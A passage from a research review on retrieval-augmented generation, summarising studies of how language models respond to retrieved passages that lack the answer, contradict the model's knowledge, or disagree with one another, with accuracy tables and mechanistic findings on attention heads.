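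The researchers built 856 multiple-choice questions from a medical database, each with five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell", and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on them. The models' wrong-answer rates were 15.6, 20.3 and 16.5 percentage points higher with family-only pages than with silent pages. These gaps overstate the effect of the pages, because the two groups contain different questions and the models answered the family-only group wrong more often even with no page. To make the groups more comparable, the table includes only questions whose wrong options were all close relatives of the right disease, and it averages the results across the three models.

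| Questions | Condition | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent page available | No page | 30 | 31 | 39 |
| | With the page | 20 | 12 | 68 |
| Family-only page available | No page | 35 | 41 | 24 |
| | With the page | 31 | 30 | 39 |

After adjusting for each question's result without a page, pages that named only the disease's family led to 7.7 percentage points more wrong answers than pages that named neither the disease nor its family (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 14.0). To compare pages on the same question, the researchers took 130 pages that named the disease and either replaced its name with that of its family or deleted the sentence. Compared with deleting the sentence, using the family name lowered abstention by 17.4 points and raised wrong answers by 5.1 points. For lovastatin, the model OLMo 2 chose the right disease without a page but switched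 to a related one after reading a page that mentioned only "hyperlipidemia".

Compared with no page, both kinds of page lowered accuracy by increasing abstention, since wrong answers also became rarer. The silent page removed almost two wrong answers for every right one, so it would have improved the score under any rule that penalises a wrong answer as heavily as it rewards a right one. The wording of the last option, "Not enough information to tell", may have contributed to the abstention, because it is literally true of a silent page.

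Neither a larger model nor an instruction to abstain fixed the guessing. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters gave wrong answers 14.7 percentage points more often on pages that named only the disease's family than on pages that named neither the disease nor its family. Telling the models to abstain when a page named only the family raised abstention on every type of page, and it lowered the share of right answers by 6.3 points on pages that named the disease. The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the guessing because the family is not one of the options. On 120 questions asked without options, no model gave the exact disease from a family-only page, and between 17.5% and 45% of the replies gave the family, which is vague but true.

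### Instructions to use only the passages

A model can also abstain because its prompt tells it to. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The document collection held evidence sentences from FEVER and ten passages that Fasolino had written. The prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". With three clean retrieved passages, the model was right 77.6% of the time. With no passages and a different prompt telling it to use its own knowledge, it was right 83.7% of the time. With three true passages on unrelated subjects, it abstained in all 147 runs, so its accuracy was 0%.

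The instruction caused the 0% score, since the no-passage test shows that the model knew most of the answers. The loss with clean passages has a similar cause. The model answered eight questions correctly on its own but not with retrieval, and in each case the search had missed the answer. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without passages but "Not enough information" with them. Retrieval also reduced the share of wrong answers from about 16% to about 10%, so it would do better under a scoring rule that penalised wrong answers heavily.

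The result is good evidence that such an instruction can push a system below its no-retrieval baseline, but it is not a reliable measure of how far. The six-point gap comes to nine runs out of 147, and the 49 question slots contained only 37 distinct questions. The two prompts also did not match, and most questions were about famous people and places, which a model answers well without retrieval.

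Fasolino also altered the retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. Among runs that had been right with clean text, 0.4% were no longer right with no passage altered, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three (95% interval 51.5% to 92.0%). Many of these losses were abstentions. Across all runs with three altered passages, the model abstained in 62.9% and repeated an altered value in 15.2%. The prompt required the model to rely on the passages, so this test cannot show what a model does when it can weigh them against its own knowledge.

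Letting a model decline to answer can lower its accuracy. In *The Powerless Noise*, models scored 3 to 11 points lower when the prompt let them reply "Unsure about answer" than when it didn't, even with the gold passage alone in the prompt, although the two prompts also differed in other wording. Removing the restriction to the passages is not always enough to restore accuracy. Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model, described earlier, stayed well below its baseline when the prompt said to use the passages only if they helped.

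### Training on texts that hold the answer

Models may fail to use their own knowledge because they were never trained to. In many reading exercises the supplied text always contains the answer, so a model trained on them can do well by always taking its answer from the text.

The most direct test is in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on an 80-billion-parameter base model (one not yet trained as an assistant). The model answered factual questions with and without documents that lacked the answer. The documents lowered its scores by 30–40% relative to its scores without them, even though training on synthetic long texts had improved its results on standard long-document benchmarks. Adding training questions accompanied by irrelevant documents shrank the drop to 10%. Part of the original drop may come from the test's prompt, which began with four worked examples whose documents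 supported the answers, unlike the documents in the test question.

Amiraz and colleagues got a similar result when they further trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, half of them with only distracting passages. On prompts that lacked the answer, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 39.8% to 68.9%. The 800 questions came from another benchmark and could not have taught the model much trivia, so it must already have known many of the answers it had failed to give. Both experiments show that training can remove much of the loss, but they do not prove that earlier training caused it, since extra practice could also correct a weakness with a different cause.

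### Attention and position

Unrelated text might also do harm by taking up attention. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced this inside five open base models, most with about 7 billion parameters. In their running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the logit of "Berlin", the raw score the model gives that word, by 1.1, whereas "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raises it by 4.8. The question is the same with and without the extra text, so this is a true comparison against no retrieval.

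The model's stored information about Germany stayed intact, but some attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, shifted part of their attention from the question to the sentence about computers. These heads added more computer-related content to the prediction, but the score of "Berlin" fell mainly because they took less from the question. Blocking about ten of them, roughly 1% of all heads, from reading the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy on four benchmarks with controlled distractors. It also largely preserved the benefit of useful passages.

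This evidence comes from interventions, so it is stronger than a correlation between attention and errors, though it covers only small base models. The work also supports the idea that candidate answers cause the distraction. Other heads, which pick out answers from the context, attended strongly to any word of the expected type and only weakly to unrelated filler. For a question about Germany's capital, for example, they attended strongly to "Madrid" even when the sentence was not about capitals.

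Prompt length seems to matter less. In *The Powerless Noise*, fourteen random passages lowered the newer models' accuracy by at most 2.6 points when the prompt was sound, although fourteen passages of 100 words make a short prompt by current standards. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes settings where the prompt contained the gold passage more often but the answers got worse. It suggests diluted attention, irrelevant evidence and competing signals as possible reasons. Retrieving more passages increases all three, so the result cannot show which one is responsible.

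Accuracy also depends on where the answer sits in the prompt. Models often use information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle" after the title of a paper by Liu and colleagues. In the table for Llama 2, moving the gold passage from beside the question to the middle of fourteen random passages cut accuracy from 58.6% to 33.7%, and the same move among distractors cut it from 41.2% to 22.8%. However, Llama 2 and Falcon sometimes did better with the gold passage in the middle than farthest from the question. *The Powerless Noise* found the same position effects under the original prompt, but it tested its improved prompts only with the gold passage next to the question, so it does not show how much a better prompt would reduce these effects.

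When no passage contains the answer, distraction and needless abstention can make a model miss a question it could have answered without retrieval. Both lower *w*, the accuracy with such passages. The answer's position in the prompt cannot explain this loss, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Position instead lowers *r*, the accuracy with good passages.

### Whether newer models still show it

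Much of the 2026 research tests models from 2024, including the models in *CLADE*, Fasolino's Llama and the newest models in Kukreja and colleagues' experiments. None of these has more than 14 billion parameters. The clearest result for a model released in 2026 is the 30–40% drop in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, which was still 10% after training aimed at removing it. The problem has therefore persisted through several generations of open models.

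There is less evidence on leading commercial models, and it is more favourable. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did at least as well with retrieved documents as without, and retrieval left GPT-5.4's score on fusion questions almost unchanged. But those tests mixed good and bad passages, and gains from the good ones can offset many answers lost to the bad ones. Measuring *w* for such a model would require giving it only passages that lack the answer and letting it use its own knowledge.

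## Why do models follow a passage that contradicts what they know?

A passage contradicts the model's own knowledge when it gives a wrong answer, but not when it only lacks the answer. If the model learned 1931 as the date for the Harrow Point lamp and the search returns only the page that gives 1947, the model has to choose between the two dates. In some experiments models almost always take the answer from the passage, and in others they mostly keep their own. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers made the passage.

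### How the experiments work

Researchers ask a question without passages and record the answer. They then alter a passage so that it supports a different answer, add it to the prompt and ask again. Counting the answers gives the memorisation ratio,

*m* / (*m* + *p*)

where *m* is the number of questions on which the model repeats its own answer and *p* is the number on which it gives the passage's answer. At 100% the model has ignored every altered passage, and at 0% it has followed every one. Answers that match neither source drop out of the ratio, so a paper that reports only the ratio can hide a lot of confusion.

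The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, since the model's first answer may have been wrong.

### Swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues introduced the ratio in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They further trained T5, a family of Google models, on questions that each came with one retrieved passage. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, rather than asking them without passages, and then replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type. In one example, the altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers that the United States fought Germany in the First World War.

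The model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a second model, trained on questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Both did this most often on questions from their own training sets, so the experiment's measure of memory partly reflects having already seen the test questions. The models rarely gave the passage's answer more than half the time, because they often gave a third answer that matched neither the original nor the passage. In a sample of 40 such answers, nearly half were words that did not appear in the passage. For example, when asked what "El Pollo Loco" means, with a passage in which "Chile" replaced "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird".

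Two of the factors that Longpre and colleagues varied, model size and the quality of the training passages, help to explain later results. Larger models relied more on memory. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Models trained on poorly matched passages tended to ignore the altered ones, while models trained on gold passages almost always followed them. This fits the earlier explanation that training on gold passages teaches a model to rely on the text.

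### Fluent false passages

Swapping a name can make a passage contradict itself. When "London" replaced "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the sentence still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models resisted swapped passages because the passages were incoherent.

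To get coherent passages, the researchers had each model answer a question and write a paragraph of supporting background. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a rival answer. A separate classifier checked that each text supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own paragraph, so the remaining answers were ones the model held fairly firmly. The models then chose between their own answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

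Models that had resisted passages with swapped names mostly accepted the fluent ones. The same models saw both kinds, so the change must come from the wording of the passage. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA for different mixtures of passages, some supporting the model's own answer and the rest supporting the rival answer.

| Model | None of 2 support the model's answer | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
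|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 91.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 83.7 |

When every passage supported the rival answer, GPT-4 kept its own answer only 8.9% of the time. With one passage supporting each answer, it kept its own 65.4% of the time, and about 80% for the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A single passage that agrees with the model seems to be enough to make it keep an answer it would otherwise give up. Passage order also had a large effect on some models. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

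These figures probably overstate how readily a model gives up a right answer in ordinary use. The prompt told the models to answer from the evidence, so in some cases they were following instructions rather than being persuaded. The experiment also included questions the models had answered wrongly without evidence, which made up 48.7% of PopQA for GPT-4. In one case, the model had named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. The researchers read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its original answer, and most involved common sense that is hard to override or a passage that did not directly contradict the answer.

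### When models yield

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, separated cases where the model is right from cases where the passage is right. They had GPT-4o write about 1,300 questions from drug-information pages, news articles, Olympic records and Wikipedia. They paired each question with the passage that answers it, then altered the answer in the passage by controlled amounts. They multiplied drug doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century either way. They gave names and places a slight, a significant or a comical change, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

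The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose each answer. In the first three columns of figures, the model was right on its own and the passage was wrong. In the last column, the reverse was true.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the passage's wrong answer | Gave neither | Took the passage's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
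| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

The paper's headline figure, that models override their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, holds for only two of the six models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Claude Opus adopted a passage's wrong answer about half as often as GPT-4o and was just as likely to accept a correct one, so a model can resist bad passages without making less use of good ones. All six models followed correct passages more often than false ones, so none was simply repeating the text.

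**Models are less likely to follow a contradicting passage when they are more confident in their own answer.** Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the words of its answer when it had no passage. They sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and fitted a line to how often the model adopted the passage's answer in each band. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject. The effect is weak, since even at the steepest slope, a model whose confidence is 10 points higher follows the passage only 4.5 points less often.

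**Models are also less likely to follow a passage when its altered value is far from a plausible one.** GPT-4o's own answer was that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives in 1975 (it was 1976). When the passage gave 1965, the model switched to 1965. When it gave 1899 or 2053, the model kept 1975. Across models and subjects, models followed the passage less often as the altered value moved further from their own answer. Small errors are therefore more likely to mislead a model than absurd ones, and they are also the kind that real documents contain, such as a mistyped digit or last year's figure. A model would probably accept a page that dates the Harrow Point lamp to 1947 but reject one that dates it to 1747.

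A model's confidence can help it choose between its own answer and the passage's. Wu and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its answer with and without the passage, ranked each against other answers of the same kind, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions where one source was right rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the system more often kept a wrong answer when the passage was right. The wording of the prompt also made a difference. GPT-4 followed the passage less often, and its choice depended more on its own confidence, when the prompt invited it to use its judgement than when the prompt forbade it to rely on previous knowledge.

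Most of these tests used a single passage. When the researchers added four more documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o adopted the false answer in 38.3% of cases instead of 58.2%, and accepted correct passages only slightly less often. For Claude Opus, the extra documents reduced acceptance of correct passages (from 90.1% to 77.8%) more than acceptance of false ones (from 28.7% to 23.7%).

### Context compliance

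Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, call it context compliance when the passage controls the answer despite conflicting with the model's own knowledge. In their worst result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 15.0% of 500 questions correctly with an ordinary RAG prompt. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and the only passage given for each one stated the most common misconception. If the question was whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, the passage would say that it does.

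That figure cannot show how much the passages reduced accuracy, because the researchers did not test the model on the same 500 questions without them. They also prompted the model to answer "based on the context". The researchers describe the test as a worst case, since a real search would seldom return only a misconception.

Their larger test includes the missing no-retrieval baseline, and retrieval helped in that test. They drew 2,250 items from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER and had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter the passages in one of four ways. The table gives the same model's accuracy on the altered passages.

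| Prompt | Swapped name | Contradiction inserted | Changed date or period | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary RAG | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Told to override passages that conflict with established facts | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Five-step decomposition | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

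Tampered passages raised accuracy by 18 points, and Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because many alterations changed one statement and left other evidence for the right answer in place. The scoring may also have credited partial or hedged answers. When the researchers checked 200 of the alterations by hand, 8% had not produced a valid conflict. The 15.0% and 63.0% figures are compatible because a passage with one error can still be useful, whereas the TruthfulQA passage held only the false claim.

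The decomposition prompt asks the model to work in five steps. The model extracts the answer that the passage implies, states the answer from its own knowledge, and compares the two. If they conflict, it isolates the statements responsible and judges whether they violate established history or science. It then chooses the most reliable answer. On the TruthfulQA questions, this raised accuracy from 15.0% to 62.0%. On the altered passages, it beat the simple instruction to override doubtful passages by 4.6 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came on swapped names and inserted contradictions, where there is one false statement to find. Most of the improvement over ordinary RAG therefore came from telling the model that the passage might be wrong.

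Removing the step that isolates the false statement lowered the average to 65.1%, and removing the comparison lowered it to 66.0%. A sham prompt of the same length, with steps such as listing the names in the question, scored 40.1%, though replies in the wrong format may account for some of that loss.

On the unaltered versions of the same items, the decomposition prompt scored 67.2%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary RAG. The prompt gains 15.1 points on altered passages and loses 17.7 on unaltered ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 17.7/(15.1 + 17.7), or 54%, of the passages are altered. Few real collections have that many bad passages. Oddly, the prompt also did better on altered passages than on unaltered ones, and the evidence left in the altered passages does not explain why.

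Another reason for caution is that Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on alterations it had written itself, and a model may handle these differently from errors that people make. Chen and colleagues reran the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which did not write the alterations. These models already scored 76–79% with ordinary RAG, and the decomposition prompt added only 2.2 to 4.6 points. The researchers did not run a paired significance test on these gains.

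A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer. Inserting a line into the reasoning that said the context was trustworthy and no conflict existed cut Gemini's accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0%, but barely changed the Claude models' accuracy. The inserted line is partly an instruction to trust the passage, so Gemini's accuracy may have fallen more because it obeyed the line than because it reasoned from it.

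### Copying and recall inside the network

These experiments count answers but don't show how the network arrives at them. To learn that, researchers have to examine the computation inside the model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total at each position, and the final total at the last position determines the score of every possible next word.

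A transformer can produce an answer by copying or by recall. In copying, an attention head attends to a word earlier in the prompt and raises that word's score. In recall, early feed-forward blocks add facts associated with a name at the name's position, and later heads carry the relevant fact to the last position. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes "memory heads" that retrieve such content from what the model learned in training. Both processes favour the same word when the passage agrees with what the model learned, but they compete when it doesn't.

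Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Competition of Mechanisms* with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying the prompt gives "Google", while recalling the fact gives "Apple". They measured the scores of both words after each layer. GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, chose the copied word 96% of the time. Early layers hardly affected the outcome, and the copied word began to score higher after the fifth of twelve layers.

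When the trained fact did win, it was mostly because a few attention heads lowered the score of the copied word, rather than because heads promoted the fact. Two of GPT-2's 144 heads produced about 70% of the effect against copying, and they did so by attending to "Google". Switching both off cut the share of cases in which the trained fact won from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying their attention to the copied word by five raised the share to 50%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same fivefold increase in three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

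In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) set up a similar conflict with capital cities. For example, they told the model that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it for the capital of France. In the middle and later layers, they found some heads that push the model towards the trained answer, which they call memory heads, and others that push it towards the passage's answer, which they call context heads. To measure one head's contribution, they ran the model normally, ran it again with the false capital replaced by a blank marker, and then repeated the normal run using that head's output from the blanked run. They took the resulting change in the balance between the two answers as the head's contribution.

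Eight models with up to 13 billion parameters gave the trained answer 49.7% of the time, and 93.7% of the time when the most influential attention heads opposing it were switched off by setting their output to zero. Switching off the heads that opposed the passage instead raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. So the trained fact is still available when the model repeats the false one, and a small share of the heads can change which one it gives.

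The experiment also partly explains confirmation bias. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, and the internal evidence showed that it copied the answer from the true statement instead of recalling it. So when one passage agrees with what the model knows, copying can lead to the same answer as recall.

Other results are harder to reconcile. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the false statements as short documents, the unmodified Llama 2 7B kept the capital it had learned in training 95.5% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the bare statements. Xie and colleagues found the opposite with fluent passages. Capitals are among the facts a model knows best, which may be part of the reason. Ortu and colleagues also found that models gave the trained answer more often when it was similar in meaning to the false one, whereas models in *ClashEval*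 accepted small changes more readily than large ones. A model may not weigh plausibility at all when it is completing a repeated sentence.

### What later work confirms and disputes

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues. They confirmed that attention determines whether the model follows the prompt or the trained fact, and that a few heads in GPT-2 and Pythia account for most of this effect. They did not find good support, in their own data or the original, for the claim that the trained fact is encoded at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone". The original prompts were supposed to include only facts that the model could complete correctly, but they found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 met that condition. The main findings held when they filtered the prompts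 properly.

The results were less clear outside the original set-up. In Llama 3.1 8B, one attention head strongly favoured the copied word, but support for the trained fact was spread over many heads. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question markedly lowered the copied word's score, so some of the original effect came from the model finishing a sentence it had just seen. The intervention that worked on GPT-2 also failed on subjects that were rare in the original prompts, more than half of which were about cars or computers.

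Researchers also disagree about whether a head has a fixed role. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified one memory head and one head that favours the context, and shifted a model's answers by scaling their outputs. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a 2025 study by Li and others found that such heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. If so, a researcher who turns down one head to protect a model from a false passage may get the opposite effect on the next prompt. The results of Jin and colleagues are weaker evidence for the same view. They chose their heads using capital cities, and on questions about which country something belongs to, the same heads raised GPT-2 XL's use of memory only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

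*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) questions whether the passage and the trained fact compete only in the later layers. It compares conflicts about names in text with conflicts about things in pictures. For text, attention to the passage in early layers suppresses the feed-forward blocks that would otherwise recall the trained fact, which would explain why the model often follows the passage. The study also found signs that later attention to the passage can sometimes support the trained answer. These findings need not contradict the work on later heads, since a passage could weaken recall early and still leave enough of it for those heads to amplify.

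Models also copy from the prompt when it doesn't contradict what they know. *Llama See, Llama Do* attributes this to a set of "entrainment heads", which raise the scores of words that have appeared in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant to the question. This tendency may partly explain why models follow false passages, where the damage is obvious. The interventions in these experiments require access to a model's internals, and the models tested are small by current standards. Nobody has shown that the same heads, or similar ones, settle conflicts in a leading commercial model.

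### The case for deference

Most builders of RAG systems want the model to follow its passages. One reason is that the passages are often newer than the model. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions in *ClashEval* correctly without a passage and 97.1% with the right article. The other reason is that some customers want answers only from their own documents. Longpre and colleagues regard reliance on memory as the fault to correct, because users can't trace an answer to a document if the model ignored it.

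Some researchers therefore train models to rely more on the passage. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to T5's training data, and the memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers had appeared in training. Accuracy on unaltered questions whose answers had not appeared in training rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, which suggests that the model benefited less from having memorised them.

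Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that ordinary training gives a model no particular reason to prefer the passage, because it rewards a correct next word equally whether the word comes from the passage or from memory. Only a passage that contradicts the model's knowledge can show which source the model used. Their dataset, *Faithfulness-QA*, provides 99,094 examples with such passages for general use. Contrastive decoding also aims to make models rely on the passage, but it does so without retraining, by boosting words that the passage makes more likely.

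In one of the method's training passages, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and in another the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes to someone named Kiyomori. A model that learns to repeat such statements probably also learns to disregard implausibility, one of the few signs that now lead models to reject a false passage.

How much a model should defer to its passages depends on how often they are correct. A model that always repeats its passage is right exactly as often as the passage is. In the break-even formula, its accuracy is 100% with correct passages and zero with false ones, so its break-even share equals its accuracy without retrieval. GPT-4o correctly answers about 9% of the news questions without retrieval, so always repeating the passage would improve its accuracy if the search found the right article for just one question in ten. For a model that already answers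 85% of the questions correctly, repeating the passage would help only if more than 85% of the passages were correct.

If a model sometimes resists false passages, a smaller share of its passages must be correct for retrieval to break even with no retrieval. Across all subjects in *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly alone and 94.1% with correct passages. When the passage was false, it kept about a third of the answers it would have got right alone. If it gets nothing right when both its own answer and the passage are wrong, its accuracy with false passages is about 15%, and its break-even share is 40%, compared with 47% if it always followed the passage. Claude Opus had almost the same accuracy as GPT-4o alone and with correct passages, but it kept 58.5% of its right answers when the passage was false, so its break-even share is 29%.

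## What do models do when the retrieved passages contradict one another?

When the retrieved passages disagree, a model cannot decide how to respond just by following them. It has to pick one answer, report several or abstain, and the right choice depends on why the passages disagree.

### How often search results disagree

The best estimate is that search results conflict for about one in four ordinary questions. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched Google for 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous. Paid annotators looked at up to ten results per question and recorded a conflict if the results, read one at a time, would lead to more than one answer. They found a conflict in about 25% of the questions, with 2.47 different answers on average. For example, the results suggested at least three release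 dates for Kendrick Lamar's first album. Conflicts occurred in almost 40% of questions starting with "How" and about 20% of those starting with "Who".

The estimate is rough. Only one annotator labelled each question, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, the new labels agreed only moderately with the originals on whether there was a conflict (Cohen's kappa was 0.615, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators' definition also counts two different answers as a conflict even when both could be true. Short search snippets make such cases more likely. Snippets for the question "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that the dates refer to different events in the company's history.

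Pham and Tran give a much higher figure, 57% of web queries, which they attribute to a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and others. That benchmark tests how models reason over conflicting web references, so the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary questions run into conflicts. Careful editing reduces contradictions but does not eliminate them. *WikiContradict* (2024) collects 253 examples from Wikipedia, all based on contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged.

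### Why passages disagree

The Toyota example comes from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which sorts disagreements by cause and describes how a model should respond to each type. The researchers collected 458 questions, ran most of them through Google and extracted the most relevant part of each page. Two annotators classified the results for each question and resolved their differences, and a third reviewed their decisions. The examples in the table are invented.

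| Type | Example | What a good answer does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page dates the lamp to "April 1931" and another to "1931" | Gives the date without hedging | 161 |
| Complementary information | Two lighthouses are called Harrow Point, and they got electric lamps in 1931 and 1952 | Gives both dates and explains the difference | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Historians dispute whether a trial lamp in 1928 counts as the first | Describes the dispute neutrally | 115 |
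| Outdated information | Pages from 2009 and 2025 name different owners of the lighthouse | Gives the current owner, perhaps mentioning the earlier one | 62 |
| Misinformation | One page wrongly dates the lamp to 1947 | Ignores that page and gives 1931 | 5 |

No simple rule works for all five cases. Listing every answer is right when two lighthouses share a name, but not when one page contains an error. Choosing the newest page gives the current owner, but it fails if that page was carelessly written.

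The researchers drew their questions from datasets known to produce conflicts, so the counts are not natural frequencies. Even so, only five of the 458 cases involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that genuine misinformation is rare among the top ten results because search engines demote unreliable pages. The count would also miss any error that every page repeated, since those pages would agree. Most experiments on false passages, including nearly all of those described earlier, use errors that researchers planted, so they show how a model reacts to a false passage but give little evidence of how often retrieval will return one.

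### How well models respond

Models often fail to recognise the type of conflict between passages. When Cattan and colleagues asked models to name it, GPT-4o was right 59.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.3%. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%. Newer models are only somewhat better. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0% on the same task, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a rerun. More reasoning did not help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 66.7% at its default thinking level, lower than at its minimum level.

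The models' answers were better than these scores suggest. With an ordinary RAG prompt, the six model versions that Cattan and colleagues tested included the correct answer 87–92% of the time on the 228 questions with a single correct answer. But this measure also counts answers that include a wrong answer alongside the correct one. Asked when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one model gave the correct premiere date, 4 April 2017, and then added that the season "was released on May 30, 2017", a date from a mistaken page.

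The researchers therefore also checked whether each answer took the right form for its type of conflict, as in the table above. Only 59–68% did. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking took the right form for just 36.2% of the questions about conflicting opinions, and its errors were giving only one side or leaning heavily towards it. When there was no real conflict, or one page was out of date, models often hedged. Telling the models the correct type raised the share of well-formed answers by 24 points on average but hardly changed how often they included the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers and agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 test cases.

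Liu and colleagues scored answers more strictly, by exact match with the expected words. GPT-4o-mini answered 42.5% of the questions with conflicting results correctly and 54.1% of the others. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 35.8% and 53.1%, and Phi-3 Medium, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 42.5% and 52.0%. The conflicts may not have caused all of the difference, since questions that produce conflicting results may be harder in other ways. The effect was smaller in a more controlled test on 3,610 other questions, where the researchers swapped the answers in some of the passages. Phi-3's accuracy fell from 30.3% with no swaps to 28.6% at a swap rate of 25% and 25.9% at 50%.

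### Ambiguity, falsehood and noise together

None of these results shows whether conflicting passages are worse than no passages, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) includes a no-retrieval baseline. Its benchmark, RAMDocs, has 500 questions about names shared by more than one person or thing. For example, the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in 1963 and the professor Michael Jordan in 1956, so a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has two right answers.

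Each question has one to three valid answers, with one to three passages supporting each. The researchers added up to two passages in which they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and up to two that were irrelevant or of low quality. On average, a question has 5.5 passages, of which 3.8 support a valid answer. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and none of the wrong answers the researchers inserted. For example, a model asked about Michael Jordan must give both 1956 and 1963 and leave out 1998, which was inserted.

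The table also covers the two benchmarks that the researchers took their other test questions from. AmbigDocs has the shared names but not the planted errors. FaithEval questions have a single right answer and passages with altered facts. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Passages | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigDocs | None | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
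| | All | 54.2 | 41.2 | 51.5 |
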